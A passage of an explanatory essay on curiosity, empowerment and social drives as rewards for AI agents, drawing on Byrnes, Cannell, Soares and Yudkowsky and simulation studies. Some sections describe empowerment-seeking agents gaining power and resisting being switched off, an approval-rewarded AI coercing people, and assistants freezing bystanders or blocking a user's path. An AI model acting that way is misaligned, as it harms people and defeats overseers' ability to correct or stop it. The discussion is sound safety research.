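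Information gain was usually best for finding states and making an accurate map, and novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. Surprise-seeking agents also explored well at first, but once they had learned the map they spent much of their time in the random room.

The layout of the states changed how the rewards ranked. Novelty was among the best rewards when the states formed a line with many ways to fall into a trap, but among the worst for finding and mapping states when they branched like a tree. A novelty-seeking agent can miss whole branches because it sometimes chooses an action it knows leads somewhere unfamiliar over one it has never tried. Gruaz and colleagues modelled the line on the experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people seemed to follow novelty, and they suggest repeating that experiment with a branching layout.

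An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures across 135 kinds of world. A mixture with more information gain was also good at finding external rewards. These agents had perfect memory and planned with a complete map of what they had learned, so the same mixture may not suit an animal or a robot with a worse memory or a less complete map.

Agents seeking empowerment explored badly in every kind of world because they had to estimate their control from their own incomplete maps. In a world of 100 states, such an agent assumes that an action it has never tried has a 1% chance of leading to each state. If it has tried none of the actions in some place, they all look the same, so the place seems to offer no control. The agents therefore stayed where they had already been. When the team gave them the true map, the agents spent most of their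 time in the source room, as the theory predicts.

Empowerment is therefore a good guide to where an agent should be once it knows how its world works, but it motivates exploration poorly. Most earlier studies had assumed that the agent already had this knowledge, and some of the others had in effect added information gain.

People seem to judge control in a similar way when they know their options. *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) reports an experiment in which 71 people chose between virtual rooms that offered different numbers of moves, some with unpredictable results. A gold coin would later appear at a random place in the room they chose. A generalised empowerment score best explained the choices of 50 people, and predicted more than 80% of those choices. Another 17 people seemed just to count the available moves. About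 two thirds of the 50 preferred a room with more places they might reach to one with fewer places they could reach for certain. Because people were choosing a room in which to collect gold, the experiment shows how they judge useful control but doesn't show whether they want control for its own sake.

### Control and plasticity

An agent that fully controls what it observes cannot learn anything new from it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a mathematical limit. It defines plasticity as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its later actions, the opposite direction to empowerment. An agent that repeats a fixed sequence of moves has no plasticity, because its observations don't affect its actions.

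Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. The mouse sees only whether the light in its current room is on. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, which gives the mouse the most new information to respond to. In the last room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse has the most control there. The rooms in between mix the two.

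For any agent, the theorem is

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m,

where both quantities cover the same period and m depends on its length and on how many observations and actions are possible. If the mouse sees a light that is either on or off at each of 100 steps, the two can add up to no more than about 100 bits. No agent can maximise both at once, and an agent that reaches the limit with one has none of the other.

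Hadi explains in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, an account of a seminar with Abel, that an agent well below the theorem's limit can increase both control and plasticity, or alternate between them. Abel describes effective exploration as causing something to happen and then responding to the result.

The definition of plasticity assigns zero to every agent in a world without chance, even an agent that learns a great deal, because its observations follow entirely from its own actions. The theorem therefore limits the signals that pass between an agent and its world, and is only a rough guide to how much the agent can learn.

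At the same seminar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that children seek gains in empowerment rather than empowerment itself. Once they have mastered a toy, they get bored and move on. This resembles a reward for learning progress and would explain why the toddler eventually leaves the light switch alone.

### Does empowerment explain human values?

Cannell argues that something like empowerment underlies most of what people value. Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, but a newborn human is decades away from having children, and no brain could plan that far ahead. Having more options helps with almost any distant goal, so evolution could produce animals that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. In examples Cannell takes from Klyubin's team, a bacterium gains options from sugar, a chimpanzee from higher status and a person from money. Cannell explains the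 desires for power, knowledge and fun in the same way, and treats sexual attraction and the love and altruism related to it as the main exceptions.

On this view, curiosity is a means to control. An agent that can't predict what its actions will do has to explore before it can control anything. Engineers might therefore not need to copy curiosity separately, because an agent that seeks control would develop it, but simulations by Gruaz and colleagues show that this is not automatic. The agent would have to account for the control it could gain by learning. Their simulated agents instead treated ignorance as a lack of control and stayed where they were.

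Cannell applies the argument to AI safety. If having more options helps people whatever they want, an AI could try to increase people's empowerment without needing a detailed model of human values. A friendly AI and a dangerous one might then differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise.

Steven Byrnes (2022) disagrees with both parts of the argument in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He argues that an infant cannot work out which actions will give it more options later in life, and thinks the brain instead has many innate drives that together tend to increase empowerment. Fear of heights keeps people from falling off cliffs, and a quick temper may discourage others from taking advantage of a person, but people have these reactions without working out the benefits. Cannell replies that infants do learn from a general signal for information and control, but mostly agrees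 that curiosity is innate. The two disagree less about curiosity than about drives such as the one for status, which Cannell thinks children learn as a way to gain control and Byrnes thinks is innate.

The more serious objection is that people want fun, beauty and friendship for their own sake. If an AI's goal was to maximise people's options, using up those options would count as a loss, just as spending would to someone who cared only about the size of their bank balance. The AI might also change what people want. Byrnes imagines one that removes people's feelings of trust and friendship, which they care about, because a system of automated contracts would coordinate them better than trust does and so give them more power.

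Cannell suggests giving the AI a target date. If it maximised people's empowerment in 2048, how they used that power in 2049 would not affect its objective. It could also learn a model of people's short-term wishes and respect those in the meantime. Byrnes accepts that a fixed date would stop the AI objecting when people use their power.

But the AI could still change people's values before the date. Cannell proposes a conservative definition of the people it should empower, so that it cannot alter them too much. Someone would then have to specify which changes are acceptable, and that would require much of the knowledge about human values that the proposal was meant to avoid needing.

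### When an agent seeks its own empowerment

Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment means rewarding it for gaining power. Money, tools and influence over people all increase the number of things the agent can bring about. In an example from Abel's team, a poker player with more chips has more possible bets and so more empowerment. Being switched off reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, so the agent has a reason to resist it. People who are free to interfere can also make the results of the agent's actions less predictable, which reduces its control.

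Agents with other goals may seek power too, because it is useful for most purposes. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, cite earlier work that found this tendency in optimal agents across a wide range of goals. Even so, a kitchen robot whose goal is to get a screwdriver has less reason to open locked drawers once it is holding one. A robot rewarded for empowerment has no such stopping point, so it would try to keep every drawer within reach and might never fetch anything. Unlike a novelty bonus, its reward would not fade as the kitchen became familiar.

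The experiments so far show only simple forms of this behaviour, such as moving to open ground, collecting materials and avoiding death. An agent that looks only a few moves ahead has no reason to accumulate money or political influence. The concern is that the same reward would lead a more capable AI, with a longer planning horizon and a better world model, to seek those too.

### Assistants that empower people

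Researchers have also tested assistants that try to increase someone else's empowerment. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques in which an assistant earned reward for the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The assistant didn't know the leader's goal, but it learned to open a door for the leader. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way so that the leader could collect a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel to keep the leader from entering a place with few options. This is a small example of the problem Byrnes raised, because the assistant kept the leader's options open by stopping it from going where it chose to go.

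*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The method trains the assistant to write code only while the continuation is predictable to a language model, then stop and leave the next decision to the programmer. This saves programmers from typing routine code, and the assistant doesn't have to infer what they are trying to build. But predictability is only a rough substitute for empowerment, and its connection to the formula depends on several assumptions.

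Helping one person can also reduce someone else's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, a user and a bystander in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They compared an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment with one that guessed the user's goal and helped achieve it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 random layouts.

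| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Guessed the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. When the assistant was more powerful, maximising the user's empowerment did much less harm than guessing the user's goal. When calculating empowerment, the team assumed that the bystander would move at random. This may partly explain the result, because the assistant already expected interruptions and had less reason to prevent them. Yang and colleagues think that the goal-guessing assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them.

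The assistant sometimes caused harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner that the user never needed to visit, and the assistant left the box there. In another, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game.

When the assistant was rewarded for the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered them, and saw no significant change in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals. The team weighted both people equally, but had no principled way to choose the weights. With many bystanders, an assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

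Even with only one person to help, more empowerment may not mean more useful power. Suppose someone might want any of four drinks. A panel with four buttons, one for each drink, gives the person 2 bits of empowerment. A panel with 20 switches for 20 coloured lights gives 20 bits but can't provide a drink, and an assistant that maximises empowerment would choose it anyway. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with a measure of how likely people are to achieve each of their possible goals, and proved that the gap between the two scores in such cases can be arbitrarily large. In randomly generated worlds, the two measures were correlated with each other and with a third, how clearly events reveal a person's goal, but the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. Measuring success at achieving goals avoids the problem with the lights, but someone first has to list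 the goals that people might have.

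## Why curiosity is easier to specify than social drives

An agent can calculate a reward for novelty, surprise or control from its own records and predictions. A reward for helping people is harder to write because it depends on what those people want or feel. Social drives in general have this difficulty because they are motives whose satisfaction depends on other minds. They include affection, the wish for status and the wish to be liked. This difficulty is one of two main reasons Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AI to have curiosity but probably not kindness. The other is that developers could build a capable AI without kindness.

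### Three groups of drives

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which has built-in circuits and supplies the rewards. Each processes sensory input separately. A mouse's brainstem, for example, has a circuit that detects a dark shape growing larger overhead, which may be a bird of prey, and makes the mouse run. Genes could not have wired this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex forms categories during the animal's life and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent birds.

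In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives that a steering subsystem might contain into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Would a future brain-like AI have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibly essential for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes |
| Everything else in humans | Kindness to friends, guilt, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders | Only if developers find out how they work and decide to add them |
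| Anything else a designer might add | Raising a bank balance, predicting stock prices | Yes, by default |

Social drives are in the second group because people with unusual social drives can still be highly intelligent. Byrnes mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, high-functioning sociopaths, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. But all of these people grew up among others, and Byrnes grants that sociopaths have some social drives, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. The examples show that intelligence does not require the usual mix of social drives, but not that it could develop without any.

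The third group includes the drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, which many developers would like AI to have. Byrnes notes that nobody knows how to implement this drive. As with kindness, the difficulty is largely that the reward depends on what is in someone else's mind.

### What each reward needs as input

Byrnes (2024) proposes a circuit for caring about other people in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The table compares the inputs this circuit would need with the inputs a surprise bonus needs.

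| Reward | Input | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise bonus | What the agent expected to observe | The world model's output |
| Surprise bonus | What it observed | The sensors |
| Caring about a friend | Whether the agent is thinking about a person | Built-in detectors for faces, voices and so on, plus learned associations |
| Caring about a friend | Whether that person is a friend or an enemy | A score that other social circuits keep up to date |
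| Caring about a friend | Whether that person feels good or bad | The agent's knowledge of its own feelings, applied to someone else |
| Caring about a friend | How much the encounter matters | The agent's own level of arousal |

Once the program has these inputs, either reward takes only one more line. For the surprise bonus, that line measures the difference between expectation and observation. Byrnes describes the social circuit in words and diagrams, but a simple formula that fits the description is

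r = f × a × p,

where f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, a is how much the encounter matters, and p is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. If a friend (f = 0.5) is unhappy (p = −0.4) and the encounter matters a lot (a = 2), the reward is −0.4, so the agent wants to cheer the friend up. If the unhappy person is an enemy (f = −0.5), the reward is +0.4, which is schadenfreude.

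Curiosity is easier to specify than social drives because its reward mostly uses inputs the agent already has. An agent that learns a world model already calculates its prediction errors to train the model, so a surprise bonus needs almost nothing extra. The bonus also works when nobody knows what the numbers in the model stand for. In the earlier example of Pathak's module, the agent predicted (0.2, 0.5) and observed (0.6, 0.2). Reversing the order of both lists leaves the squared error at 0.25, because the sum doesn't depend on which feature is which.

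Now suppose the second number happens to represent how happy a friend looks. A reward for the friend's happiness would have to use only that number. If the order of the numbers were reversed, the reward would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 with no change in the friend's mood.

Surprise bonuses depend on good features, and agents with poor ones have gotten stuck in front of noisy TVs. But designers can improve the features with general methods, such as training the agent to guess its own actions, without having to say what any feature means.

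In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes groups curiosity with human social drives because both depend partly on what is going on inside the agent. Most rewards in machine learning depend only on what the agent does or on the state of the world. Engineers have already built one reward of this kind, curiosity, but they lack a way to find the part of the agent's internal state that matters for social drives.

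### Finding a friend in an unlabelled model

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, who says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. This hurts, so on his theory your steering subsystem must have reacted. But your ideas of Rita, politics and the remark's implication are patterns of activity that your cortex learned, and they have no labels that the steering subsystem could read. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

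Learning alone cannot solve the problem. A learning algorithm could learn to connect such patterns with hurt feelings only if some other signal indicated, at least occasionally, when an insult had occurred.

Goslings seem to solve a simple version of the problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, nearly always its mother, and follows it. Byrnes suggests that during those hours a crude visual detector picks out anything roughly mother-like and trains another circuit to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops for good, and the gosling gets a reward for staying close to that object. The detector is crude enough that goslings without a mother have fixed on boots and boxes.

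What another animal feels is harder to detect than where it is. Byrnes thinks the human brain does it roughly as follows, using the example of a stressed colleague called Zoe:

1. A built-in detector responds to Zoe's face or voice and switches on a signal that means "thinking of a person".
2. Attention moves to Zoe, and for a fraction of a second the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings.
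3. The part of the world model that represents feelings settles on whatever best fits Zoe, which is stress.
4. A circuit that has learned to recognise the brain's own stress responds to this. Because the signal from the first step is on, the steering subsystem treats the stress as Zoe's.

If this is right, the steering subsystem can react to what other people seem to feel but not directly to what they see or think. It has built-in signals for stress and pleasure, but none for a saxophone Zoe might be looking at.

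The same circuit might also produce the wish to be liked. People who make eye contact with us are usually thinking about us, so the circuit would often be active when it can detect how others feel about us. Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked may therefore need less machinery than their variety suggests. An engineer would then be held back less by the amount of code required than by not knowing what to write.

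Byrnes is confident about the built-in detectors and the circuits that learn from them, fairly confident about the method of reading feelings, and much less confident about the circuit for compassion and spite. Nobody has located the "thinking of a person" signal in the brain. Byrnes guesses it is in the hypothalamus and suggests looking for it by tracing the outputs of the brain's face detector.

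A social reward also has to work when nobody else is there. *Value Internalization* (2024) discusses this problem in children, who learn from praise and smiles but must eventually manage without a caregiver present. Adults can get a social reward from a thought alone, such as realising that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. A surprise bonus avoids this difficulty because an agent can always access its own predictions.

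### Does empathy come free?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that brains like ours develop empathy without any special circuit. Byrnes quotes his argument in *Against empathy-by-default*. A brain cannot try every situation to see how rewarding it is, so it learns to predict rewards from its world model. If the model represents "I am in pain" and "he is in pain" in similar ways, the brain may predict something bad in both cases, and so come to dislike other people's pain too.

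Byrnes replies that the brain would soon correct this mistake. A child who loves tofu may expect to like feta the first time they see it, but one bite teaches them the difference. In the same way, watching a friend eat does not fill the child's own stomach, so the brain learns that only the child's own eating brings a reward. Byrnes agrees that the two representations continue to overlap, and the theory about Zoe relies on that overlap, but he disputes that it can motivate anyone for long.

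One reader suggested that the correction might never happen in a close-knit group, where other people's wellbeing does predict one's own. Byrnes answered that people readily drop what they learned in childhood once their circumstances change. As a child he was not allowed to drive, but he started driving without hesitation when he was old enough. If something does prevent the correction, an engineer would have to copy whatever that is.

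Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied simulated agents that each had to keep their own internal state healthy. Some agents could observe their partner's internal state, while others had a state that got worse when their partner's did. In all three simple environments, agents helped each other only when their states were linked in this second way. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reports the same pattern. These results fit Byrnes's view that knowing how others feel does not by itself make an agent care. They are a weak test of Millidge's idea, however, because the agents could read their partner's state directly and didn't need to understand it by analogy with their own.

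### A need for company

Some social drives are much simpler than caring about a friend. According to Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave social interaction*, the Harvard neuroscientist Catherine Dulac suspected that the need for company works like hunger. She expected to find one set of neurons that signals the need and another that signals when the animal has had enough, as there are for food.

Dulac's group found two such sets in mice, in a part of the hypothalamus called the medial preoptic nucleus (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025, *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*). They separated adult female littermates for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister afterwards, and an hour together made up for five days apart. One set of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and quickly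 fell silent when its companion returned. The other set did the reverse.

The first set seems to drive the behaviour. When the experimenters used light to switch these neurons on in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. They also avoided a chamber where the neurons were switched on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Switching the neurons off in isolated mice reduced their interest in company. This is strong evidence for a circuit dedicated to one social need, at least in female mice.

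The need also seems separate from curiosity. Isolated mice did not investigate objects more than other mice did, and they were less drawn to unfamiliar mice than usual.

Mice appear to detect company mainly by touch. The strain with the strongest need for company goes blind, and mice from a sighted version of the strain behaved in much the same way. According to The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, touch activates the second set of neurons and reduces the need for company. The skin provides a usable signal, so the circuit does not have to find other minds in a learned model.

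An engineer could imitate this need with a timer and a touch sensor, which would take no more code than a surprise bonus. So curiosity is not easier to specify than every social drive. But the imitation would not make a robot care about whoever touched it, and anything else that pressed the sensor in the right way might satisfy the imitated need just as well.

Simple signals may even explain some kindness in animals. Rats will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it, and Byrnes suggests that they might find a happy squeak rewarding. Such a signal can work well in a rat because a rat has few ways to produce it without helping, but a capable AI might find many. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI rewarded for people's approval kidnaps their families to force them to give it.

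### Usefulness and commercial incentives

Curiosity also occurs in animals much simpler than humans, which shows that it doesn't require anything like a human brain. Many species prefer new things, although Oudeyer and colleagues note that animals also show fear of novelty. But goslings and mice have social drives too, so this evidence is only a weak reason to think curiosity is easier to specify.

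A better argument is that curiosity helps with almost any task, from finding a screwdriver to designing a solar cell, while kindness to friends helps with far fewer. Some researchers dispute that an agent needs a separate drive to explore, but few would deny that exploring helps.

Developers therefore have a commercial reason to include curiosity if it makes their systems more capable. Byrnes expects them to take the most direct route by copying the learning subsystem, adding the first group of drives, and thinking about the second group only once the system works. Developers would also be tempted by obvious rewards from the third group, such as one for a rising bank balance, because these are easy to write and work well until the AI is clever enough to raise the balance by borrowing or stealing.

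Companies can also make money from AI that people find considerate, but they can reward only the behaviour they see. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. Although the first sounds much better, the two are the same in practice, because either applies only when someone detects the lie. Language models also learn considerate behaviour from human writing, but that does not tell engineers how to write a reward for caring about people.

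Byrnes also thinks few people are working on the problem. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest covers how to maximise it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI mostly study how the brain learns from rewards rather than the circuits that produce them.

### Social rewards that work in simulations

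Researchers have written social rewards for artificial agents, and some are about as short as a curiosity bonus. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed one from economics that makes agents dislike unequal outcomes. With N agents, each one receives

U = r − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r − r_j, 0),

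where r is the agent's own reward and r_j is the reward of another agent j. The first sum is a simple version of envy and the second a simple version of guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which makes envy a hundred times stronger. If an agent gets 2 points while four others get 4, 2, 2 and 0, envy costs it 2.5 points and guilt costs it 0.025, so its total is about −0.53.

The team tested this in two games for five players who collect apples. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless a player leaves the orchard to clear away waste, which earns that player nothing directly. In Harvest, apples grow back only if players leave some nearby. Ordinary agents did badly in both. Guilt helped in Cleanup when enough agents had it, because agents that only picked apples lost some of their reward when they got ahead of the others. Envy worked better in Harvest, even when only one agent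 in five had it, because that agent fined players who took too many apples.

At each step, the program showed every agent a running total of each player's rewards, so the agents did not have to work out how well the others were doing. Because rewards arrive at different times, older ones counted for less. No such display exists for people's feelings. Researchers still give agents this kind of information. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), one set of comparison agents dislikes inequality, and another receives the average reward of the whole group.

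A reward for influence needs less specification. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. The reward measures how much the probabilities of another agent's next actions, given what the first agent did, differ from their average over everything the first agent might have done. For example, a neighbour might turn left 90% of the time when the first agent moves and 10% of the time when it stands still. If the first agent is equally likely to do either, the average is 50%, and the first agent earns 0.53 bits either way. It earns nothing if the neighbour ignores it. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a social form of empowerment.

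One agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so when it moved, the other agents could tell that there were apples they could not see. Agents with this reward never saw one another's rewards, but groups of them collected more apples in both games than groups of inequity-averse agents did.

At first, the program calculated influence by accessing the other agents' networks. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions from their observed behavior. This removed much of the outside help, but the program still gave each agent a list of the others' latest actions. It also gave the reward only when the agent being influenced was in view, so it needed every agent's location. Rewarding influence also doesn't ensure kindness. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent might influence another in uncooperative ways, and a threat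 is an obvious example.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes agents that estimate others' rewards without seeing them. Each agent applies what it has learned about its own rewards to another agent's situation. This resembles the last step in Byrnes's account of Zoe, where a circuit trained on one's own stress responds to someone else's. Yoshida and Man's agents similarly learned to infer a partner's internal state from its displays of emotion, by working backwards from how they displayed their own emotions.

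More recent artificial social rewards therefore work without the program revealing how well every agent is doing, but they depend on the agents resembling one another. Players who all want apples can judge each other's situation by their own. An AI that has never been hungry or in pain would judge a person's feelings poorly if it had only its own rewards to go by.

Identifying people, by contrast, has become easy. Byrnes considers it trivial with today's tools to write a program that recognises human speech, and cameras can find faces. A designer could supply many of the labels these games provide about who is present and what they are doing. The hard part is connecting those labels to what people feel, in a way that still works once the AI has learned to fool the detectors.

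### The social side of human curiosity

Human curiosity is partly social. Many people would rather hear why two neighbours have stopped speaking than study how pebbles are arranged on a path, even though the pebbles may be harder to predict. A surprise bonus rewards prediction errors whether or not they concern people, so an agent with one would be interested in gossip only while it predicted it poorly.

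Byrnes worries that curiosity alone would give an AI no reason to take an interest in people, or even in the physical world. It might look forever for patterns in clouds, or internally run Rule 110, a simple rule for turning one row of black and white squares into the next that produces endlessly complicated patterns. A reward for learning progress would not necessarily prevent this, because there could always be another pattern to learn.

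Human babies seem to have some protection against this problem. Evidence from newborns suggests that the brainstem directs their attention to faces and speech sounds. The cortex then gets plenty of practice at predicting people, even when other things are more surprising. Byrnes therefore lists attention to people and language alongside curiosity among the drives that general intelligence may need.

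This social part of curiosity should be fairly easy to copy, because the agent would not need to know what anyone felt. A designer could, for instance, triple the surprise bonus whenever a detector picks up human speech. The detector would make mistakes, such as responding to a parrot, but the agent would still learn a lot about people.

It is less clear that the brain does it this way. Given the overlap that Ahmadlou's team found in mice, curiosity about others may come partly from the same machinery as curiosity about things, with built-in attention only directing it. In either case, a machine with both curiosity and this built-in attention would have a reason to study people closely but no reason to be kind to them. Byrnes thinks the machine might need the built-in attention only early in training, and he thinks the same about curiosity.

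## Whether a capable AI needs a curiosity drive at all

Curiosity is useful because it leads an agent to information that helps it later. An agent that could work out in advance which information would help might not need a curiosity drive. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a very capable AI to work this way. Soares argues in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an AI with difficult goals will have to notice what surprises it and look for explanations, but need not want explanations for their own sake, as people often do. Similarly, an AI sent to fetch coffee can avoid walking in front of trucks without fearing death, because it knows it can't fetch the coffee after a truck has hit it.

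### Calculating what information is worth

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. The first gives a certain reward of 10, and the second is equally likely to give 0 or 18. A test would show which reward the second option gives, but running it would subtract 1 from the agent's total.

| Plan | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 10 | 10 |
| Take the unknown option | ½ × 0 + ½ × 18 | 9 |
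| Test, then take the better option | ½ × 10 + ½ × 18 − 1 | 13 |

The agent tests first because 13 is more than 10, even if it has no interest in the answer itself. The test raises the average from 10 to 14 before its cost is subtracted. The value of the information is therefore 4, which is the most the agent should pay for it.

Information has this kind of value only if it could change what the agent does. If the unknown option paid 0 or 9, the agent would take the safe option whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing. The test provides exactly 1 bit in both cases, so a bonus for information gain would reward it equally. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculating the value of information is more efficient than having a curiosity drive, because an agent that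 calculates doesn't get distracted by things like useless puzzle games.

Calculation can also lead an agent to try an option that looks worse. Suppose the agent faces the same choice ten times and no test is available. If it tries the unknown option once, it gets 9 on average that turn, then an average of 14 on each of the other nine turns because it knows which option is better. Its expected total is 135, compared with 100 if it always takes the safe option.

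Such an agent looks curious at first but stops exploring when it has too little left to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then keep making the best one forever.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether exploration can develop without a bonus for it. They trained a language model to choose among three levers, each with its own chance of paying out. The chances stayed the same for 30 rounds on average and then changed. On a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means always knowing the best lever, the model scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling, a standard method, scored 0.61. Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts as if it were true.

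The model's score fell to about zero when the chances changed after every round, because nothing it learned stayed useful. The score also fell to about zero when the model's memory was too short.

The model may not have been calculating the value of information, however. It explored the levers about as well when training gave it no credit for payouts in later rounds, and Rentschler and Roberts suspect that random-looking variation in its estimates had much the same effect as Thompson sampling. But in a small grid with a hidden goal, credit for later rounds raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

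The model also never had to find the rewards by itself, since it trained on recordings of random actions. Random actions are enough to find out which of three levers gives the most reward, but they hardly ever score a point in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Learning before the agent can calculate

One reader of *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* agreed that a superintelligence could plan its exploration, but asked how an AI would get to that stage. Cannell shares this doubt, arguing that the real world, unlike an Atari game, doesn't provide a running score, so a learner needs an intrinsic reward such as curiosity or empowerment. Byrnes also expects systems without a curiosity drive not to learn well.

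Many common learning algorithms can't do the calculation in the table above. According to *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025), these algorithms act as if their beliefs will never change. Such an agent expects 10 from the safe option and 9 from the unknown one. It plans to take the safe option whatever the test shows, so it values testing at only 10 − 1 = 9 and never tests.

A curiosity bonus of more than 1 would make this agent run the test. It would then do as well as an agent that calculates, but it would also run the test when the unknown option is worth either 0 or 9, where testing is useless. Designers accept this kind of waste because a full calculation has to cover everything the agent might learn and what it would do in each case. With just ten yes-or-no tests, there are 1,024 possible sets of results.

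Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how much a bonus helps agents depending on how far ahead they plan. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Some versions of the bird were rewarded only for eating, while others also got a bonus for doing things they hadn't done recently in the same place. When the bird could plan eight moves ahead, far enough to reach any worm, the bonus didn't help. When it planned fewer moves ahead, the bonus helped, sometimes as much as planning two moves further.

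Good planning was not always enough. In a second test, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it saw a worm only when standing on it and couldn't keep track of where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating, it found fewer than one worm per 100,000 moves. With the bonus, it found about 7,500, compared with 11,500 for a bird that did keep track. The experimenters had searched for the bonus size that worked best, so a bonus a designer guessed would probably help less.

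These results support Cannell and Byrnes on inexperienced or limited agents, and Soares and Yudkowsky on very capable ones. A curiosity bonus is likely to be most needed in the kind of brain-like AI Byrnes describes, which learns from scratch. An AI that has already learned a lot from human writing has less to discover by trial and error.

Byrnes mostly agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that the finished system wouldn't need a separate curiosity drive. A chess program doesn't need a separate drive to protect its queen, because it can learn that losing the queen usually leads to losing the game. A person may read a boring book because it will help with something they want to do. Byrnes thinks an AI could also seek information because it helps with its goals, once it understood itself and the world well enough.

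### Information with no foreseeable use

The agent choosing between two options knows what the test could show and what each answer is worth, but often both are unknown. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who notices an odd patch of dirt. The person has no particular reason to dig there, but might find buried treasure by digging out of curiosity.

They answer that an AI could learn how often such investigations turn up something valuable, even if it can't predict what it will find. If one odd patch of ground in 1,000 hides a reward of 500, digging earns 0.5 on average, and the agent should dig whenever the penalty for the effort is less than that. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom but look at discoloured ground only when that takes little effort.

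But rare benefits are hard to estimate from experience. After digging up 200 patches, the agent has an 82% chance of having found nothing, and it might wrongly stop. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution needed millions of examples to shape human curiosity, while a superintelligence could generalise from far fewer. They also doubt that human curiosity is well tuned, since students often find stories about Thor more interesting than the mathematics of lightning, which is much more useful. The reply is convincing for the kinds of things an AI has met before, but when the AI meets something unlike anything in its experience, it has to rely on its initial assumptions.

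Bad assumptions can stop even an agent that calculates perfectly from exploring. The standard example of such an agent is AIXI, an idealised design that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate and calculates which actions will bring the most reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter gave AIXI a strong initial belief that departing from a certain plan would end all future reward. As long as the plan brought some reward, AIXI followed it and never discovered that the belief was false.

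A milder false belief would also keep the agent with two options from testing. If it thinks the test has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, testing seems worth about 3 instead of 13. The agent then takes the safe option and never learns that the test is harmless.

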